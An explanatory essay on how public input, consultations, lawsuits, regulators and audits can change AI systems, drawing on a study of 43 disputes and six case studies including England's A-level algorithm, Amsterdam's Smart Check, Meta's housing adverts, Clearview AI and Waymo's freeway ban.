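The researchers also ran almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, or if they spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four rival models. If the same holds for agents representing real people, those who can afford a better agent, or know how to instruct one, would have more influence. The experiment did not change any AI model or company policy.

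*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a way to handle the disagreements that Anthropic's experiment left out. Citizens would keep revising a model's constitution and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. In simulations, the process still worked when half the citizens acted in bad faith. But the simulations assumed that 75% of the deliberating body's members had good intentions, and assembling such a body would be much of the difficulty.

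### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give people. Her ladder has eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. On the bottom two, officials try to win people over or "cure" them of their objections. On the middle three, people can learn about a plan and comment on it, but can't make anyone listen. They share or hold the power to decide only on the top three.

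*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) places most participatory AI projects on the informing and consultation rungs. OpenAI's survey belongs on the consultation rung, because the company chose the questions and could reject any answer. The decision about Claude 3 belongs there too. Anthropic's experiment came closer to partnership because votes determined most of the experimental model's constitution, although the organisers moderated the rules and set the cut-off. The DeepMind study tested a method that a company could use on almost any rung, depending on what it promised to do with the result.

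Ratings don't fit on the ladder. The people who pressed thumbs-up in 2025 helped change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, which is more than most consultations achieve. But they were judging single answers and had no say in how OpenAI used their ratings.

### Should companies have the final say?

One argument for leaving the decision to companies is that the people who respond are rarely representative. Users who rate answers choose to do so, GPT-4o's defenders were a small group of enthusiasts, and even the two careful consultations left out people who knew nothing about generative AI or couldn't read English. A company can also consider harms that participants don't see. A person ranking four responses to one prompt may reasonably like a political message tailored to one person, without considering what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them. Someone also has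 to decide whose preferences to follow when people want incompatible things.

These are good reasons not to do whatever users ask, but they don't show that the company should decide. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, points out that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process. The company also has commercial interests, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is rejecting a popular proposal for safety or for profit. Company discretion doesn't guarantee caution either. In April 2025, OpenAI had full discretion and launched a popular model despite its own testers' doubts.

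In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic needs to be able to amend the constitution easily at this stage, but notes that the company doesn't say who has to approve a change. If it did, the public would at least know whom to persuade.

A company could also give up some discretion where mistakes would do little harm. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, such as those against helping with catastrophic harm, from defaults that users can override, such as tone. The company could keep control of the hard rules but commit in advance to adopting the public's choice on a published list of defaults. Users who disliked a chosen default could override it, and anyone could see if the company broke its promise.

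## When can outside input change an AI system?

Companies can ignore what the public tells them in consultations and reject the appeals they hear. People who fail to get a change through these channels sometimes turn to protests, lawsuits, regulators or the press. Pi and colleagues studied what happens when they do.

### Forty-three disputes

The researchers took candidate cases from the AI Incident Database, news reports and two earlier academic studies. They screened 87 and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases and settled these by finding more evidence.

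Individuals mostly challenged decisions that had already hurt them, while unions and employee groups often objected before any harm occurred. Campaign groups either supported individuals or acted for a wider population. Pi and colleagues also count regulators as challengers where legal gaps or national borders leave them little power over a company.

The organisations they challenged responded in six ways:

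| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer, was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at a US eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
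| Defend the system | Arkansas officials called an algorithm that cut disabled people's care hours "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Keep the system secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability support budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on monitoring them |

Several of these defences failed. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer, and a court rejected Clearview's argument. But even a bad defence can delay challengers for years. The Idaho lawsuit began in 2012. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the claimants argued instead that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. A court held the state in contempt for its delays in March 2025, and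 the state had still not finished replacing the formula in 2026.

Outcomes included relief for individuals, changes to a system and new laws. Based on the study's list of cases, the organisation abandoned the contested system or plan in 16 of the 43, and seven of those disputes ended within the year. Six cases produced a symbolic response or nothing. Wider change sometimes came before any individual remedy. Character.AI, for example, stopped open-ended conversations between its chatbots and under-18s before courts had resolved any of the families' lawsuits.

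The 37% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often challenges get a system withdrawn. The two earlier studies covered AI harms and decisions to discontinue systems, so abandoned systems were more likely to enter the sample. Publicity also distorts the rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputes succeed. If researchers hear about 40% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, they will find 40 successes and 45 failures, and calculate a success rate of 47% instead of the true 10%.

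Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the outcomes:

- how concrete the harm was, and how clearly it could be traced to somebody;
- how broad and visible the challengers' coalition was;
- what it would cost the organisation to give way, including whether it had an alternative;
- whether anyone could enforce a decision against it;
- how the challengers framed their case.

Two disputes at Google illustrate the third factor. Employees' protests led the company to leave Project Maven, a US military AI contract. Similar protests did not get it to leave Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government that does not let Google withdraw its services. Both groups of employees had organised and attracted publicity, so the difficulty of leaving plausibly explains the different outcomes.

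The study can't test its five factors, though, because the researchers derived them from the same 43 cases and knew how each had ended. Harm tends to look clear and traceable once an organisation has admitted it.

### Six cases compared

The six cases below differ in who complained, who had power over the system and how far the change went.

| Case | Outside input | Who could alter the system | What changed | Time taken | Was the change checked? |
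|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's A-level grades | Protests and legal threats | The exams regulator and ministers | Teachers' grades replaced the algorithm's | 4 days | No, as there were no exam results to compare |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Objections from benefit recipients, and experts' advice | The city government | The city dropped the model | Months, after years of development | A live pilot tested an earlier fix |
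| Meta's housing adverts | An outside audit and a federal discrimination case | Meta, under a court-supervised settlement | Meta changed who sees the adverts | Nearly 4 years | Yes, by an appointed reviewer and by academics |
| Clearview AI in Europe | Complaints, then fines and orders from regulators | Clearview | Little that outsiders can see | Unresolved after more than 4 years | Clearview gave the French regulator no proof of compliance |
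| Waymo in California | Road incidents, some of them on video | Waymo, and the state agency that issues its permit | Driverless cars left the state's freeways | 6 days | Not yet |
| New York City agencies' AI | A state audit | The city | The city carried out some recommendations | 3½ years | Yes, by the same auditor |

The British government cancelled A-level exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, then ran an algorithm that used each school's past results to turn its rankings into grades, so an excellent student at a school that rarely got top grades could be marked down. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades and affected state schools most. The prime minister called the results "robust", but four days after students received them the government switched to the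 teachers' grades.

The government could act this fast because schools had already submitted the teachers' grades. Expert input had achieved much less before then. In April the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two advisers, but the Society would not accept Ofqual's confidentiality terms. Teachers had awarded far more top grades than students normally get, so in switching to their grades the government probably replaced one kind of error with another.

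Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city took expert advice, tested for bias and consulted a council that included benefit recipients. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, and the developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. When the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did not outperform caseworkers. The city then dropped the model, as the benefit recipients had wanted, but it seems to have done so because of the pilot's results rather than the recipients' objections.

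**Housing adverts.** In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts aimed at identical audiences and recorded who saw them. The audience for taxi-driving job adverts was about 75% Black, and the audience for lumber job adverts was about 90% male. The racial mix also varied between housing adverts. The researchers had not asked for these differences, so Facebook's delivery algorithm must have produced them. The study provided public evidence that the problem went beyond advertisers' own choices, but it did not start the US housing department's case, since the department had charged Facebook with discrimination a few days before the study appeared.

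A 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice required Meta to make the audience that saw a housing advert more similar to the audience eligible to see it. Meta introduced a system for this in January 2023, and an outside reviewer checked the results against agreed targets. One target was that, by the end of that year, the sex makeup of the two audiences would differ by no more than 10% for 91.7% of the adverts covered.

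Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the remedy in 2025 and found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people. If 500 women see an advert once each and 100 men see it five times each, both groups account for 500 views. A reviewer who checked only whether the agreed targets were met would miss this flaw in the targets themselves.

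Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces, built from billions of photographs it collected online. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total and ordered it to stop processing people's data unlawfully. Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying, on the grounds that it has no European office or customers.

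Clearview has given way to legal pressure elsewhere. It left Canada in 2020 while privacy commissioners were investigating it. In 2022 it settled the Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. It had customers to lose in both countries, and an American court could enforce a judgment against it.

In May 2026, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into closed work zones on California freeways. One passenger posted that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled the cars for a software update and announced in late July that the rides would resume (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

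On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closed work zone, and the next day one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo said nobody was hurt in the work-zone incident. It stopped freeway rides in other states, which the order doesn't cover. It also issued two more recalls, which apply to all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

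The summer update didn't solve the problem, but it may have helped. Waymo's recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. To tell whether incursions became rarer, outsiders would need to know how many such zones the cars encountered before and after the update.

In February 2023, before auditing enforcement of the hiring-software law, the State Comptroller examined how New York City agencies managed their own AI. He found that the city had no effective framework and that agencies had improvised incomplete approaches. In August 2026, his office reported that the city had only partially implemented his recommendations (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). The recommendations concerned policies and oversight, so the city could implement all of them without making any system more accurate or fair.

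### Who can use the rule?

The New York audit told the public something about the city's AI without giving a resident anything to use against it. In a November 2026 paper, Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for finding such gaps in any law, policy or register:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

A document that answers only the first two makes AI visible to the state but does not help anyone contest it. Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an agency's duty from a right the affected person can invoke. North Carolina's policy, for example, tells agencies to notify people who may be affected by their AI, but states that it creates no enforceable rights. If a benefits office forgets to notify a claimant, a manager can reprimand the staff, but the claimant can't use the policy to demand the notice. She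 may still have an ordinary right of appeal, but she is unlikely to question the AI's part in the decision if nobody has told her that AI was used.

A study based on one state's AI documents and interviews with nine members of its AI council found that duties to record and monitor AI were already in force, but that there was no AI-specific right to challenge or correct a decision made with it. One reason is that a governor can order agencies to list their systems, while most enforceable rights need a vote in the legislature.

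Rights that depend on the executive are also easier to remove. US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements to tell people when AI was used and to let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals.

Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study of Canada's federal AI register as another example of making AI systems visible without making them contestable. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on the register, which the government published in November 2025. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear on it, and 86% of the systems are for internal use. Entries cover what a system does and who developed it, but rarely how staff learn to use it or recognise its mistakes.

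One entry describes a border agency tool that searches 28 banks of personal information and flags high-risk travellers and goods. Travellers can learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether it flagged them or how to object if it did.

This criticism applies only to the register. A separate government directive covers automated decisions and provides some recourse, although the executive can amend it. Many of the listed systems help staff search documents or write summaries, and few outsiders would need to contest those. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend that such registers list the people each system affects and how they can appeal.

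### Why weak channels survive

Two older bodies of research help explain why institutions keep audits and complaint systems that change little. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's own control systems instead of its work, and that these audits reassure outsiders whether or not the work improves.

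Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation can keep the audit separate from its real work by having a compliance department satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit can change the work itself, so that staff put their effort into whatever is easiest to document. When an audited organisation then fails, the usual remedy is more auditing, so failures seldom discredit auditing itself.

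The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left it unclear what they had to do to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 American organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written procedures, which showed a commitment to the law without necessarily changing who got hired or promoted. She later argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance. Employers had thus helped define the law meant to restrain them. Something similar happens when an auditor of an online platform adopts the platform's own definition of a "timely" reply.

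Both accounts fit X's change of auditor. The new auditor's report was milder, but there was no public sign that X had dealt with the earlier criticism. The accounts don't explain as well why some audits do lead to changes. Neither requires anyone to act in bad faith. Members of North Carolina's council told Gaikwad and colleagues that the agencies were short of staff. An office can add an inventory to its existing paperwork, but a complaints body with real power needs investigators and legal standards.

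Gaikwad and colleagues warn that such visible measures may win public trust before people have any protection, and that legislators may then see less need to provide it. They have not shown that this happens, but they suggest a way to test it. North Carolina's plan includes a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. If officials miss these dates and cite the published plan as proof that residents are safe, the warning will look justified.

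The best defence of weak channels is that they create records that someone with more power can use later. California's DMV could call Waymo's incursions "recurring" in November because the May incursions were on record. The Comptroller could measure the city's progress in 2026 because he had published specific recommendations in 2023. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners who can't yet get a system withdrawn should gather evidence first, for instance through coordinated freedom-of-information requests.

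This defence works for channels that leave a dated, specific and public record. It is much weaker for a complaints inbox that only the company can read, unless a court or regulator later demands the contents. It also offers little to people harmed in the meantime. An Idaho resident who lost support in 2012 may have helped to build a good record but died before the new system was in place.

### Testing five conditions

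Campaigners and researchers often propose conditions under which outside input should change an AI system. Six cases chosen for their variety can show whether a system sometimes changes when a condition is absent, or stays the same when it is met, but they can't show how much each condition matters.

**Binding authority.** The DMV's order and Meta's settlement show that binding authority can achieve a lot. But Clearview has resisted several binding orders, because the regulators can't easily reach its money or its computers. Systems can also change without an order. The operators of the A-level algorithm and Smart Check abandoned them before any court or outside regulator required it, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because its customers complained. An order therefore matters only if someone can enforce it, and it matters most when the operator would prefer to carry on.

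**A duty to reply by a deadline.** The six cases offer little evidence that such a duty changes AI systems. France gave Clearview two months to comply and later added a €5.2 million penalty because the company had sent no proof of compliance. The deadline that mattered for A-levels was practical, because universities were about to fill their places and grades corrected in October would have been of little use. X met a duty of this kind while rejecting its first auditor's main recommendations.

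**Standing for affected people.** A-level students won even though they could not appeal directly and had to rely on their schools. Amsterdam's benefit recipients had a formal say, but the city ran the pilot over their objections. Europeans can complain about Clearview to a regulator, but this has so far helped them little. Standing was more useful in the housing case, because US law lets people and organisations harmed by housing discrimination sue. Fair-housing groups used that right to win restrictions on Facebook's targeting tools in 2019, three years before the federal settlement.

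Authorities can also correct a system even when the people it affects can't contest it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI and found this pattern in US criminal sentencing. Courts and states have restricted or withdrawn software that predicts reoffending, but defendants still can't inspect the algorithm that contributed to their sentence. One person made all the ratings, so they are best treated as an informed opinion.

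**A workable alternative.** This explanation fits the cases best. England could use teachers' grades, Amsterdam could rely on its caseworkers, and Waymo could keep driving on city streets. Meta could change how it delivered housing adverts without touching most of its advertising business. Clearview had no workable alternative in Europe, because its product depends on having as many faces as possible, and it says it can't tell from a photograph where somebody lives. The New York agencies are an exception. They could have adopted better procedures without giving up any systems, but the city did only part of what the Comptroller recommended, so even an easy alternative may not be enough when doing nothing is easier.

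Later checks do more to explain whether a change worked than whether it happened. The government replaced the A-level grades without such a check, and Meta's new system was already running when academics discovered its side effects. Amsterdam did better by testing its fix on real applications before relying on it.

The DMV has used its authority to require a check. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle work zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. The strength of this evidence will depend on the size of the test. If the cars got through 30 closed work zones without a mistake, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 without a mistake, it could still be about 1%, which might mean several incursions a year for a fleet that meets hundreds of closures. The DMV would therefore need to keep counting incursions after the cars return.
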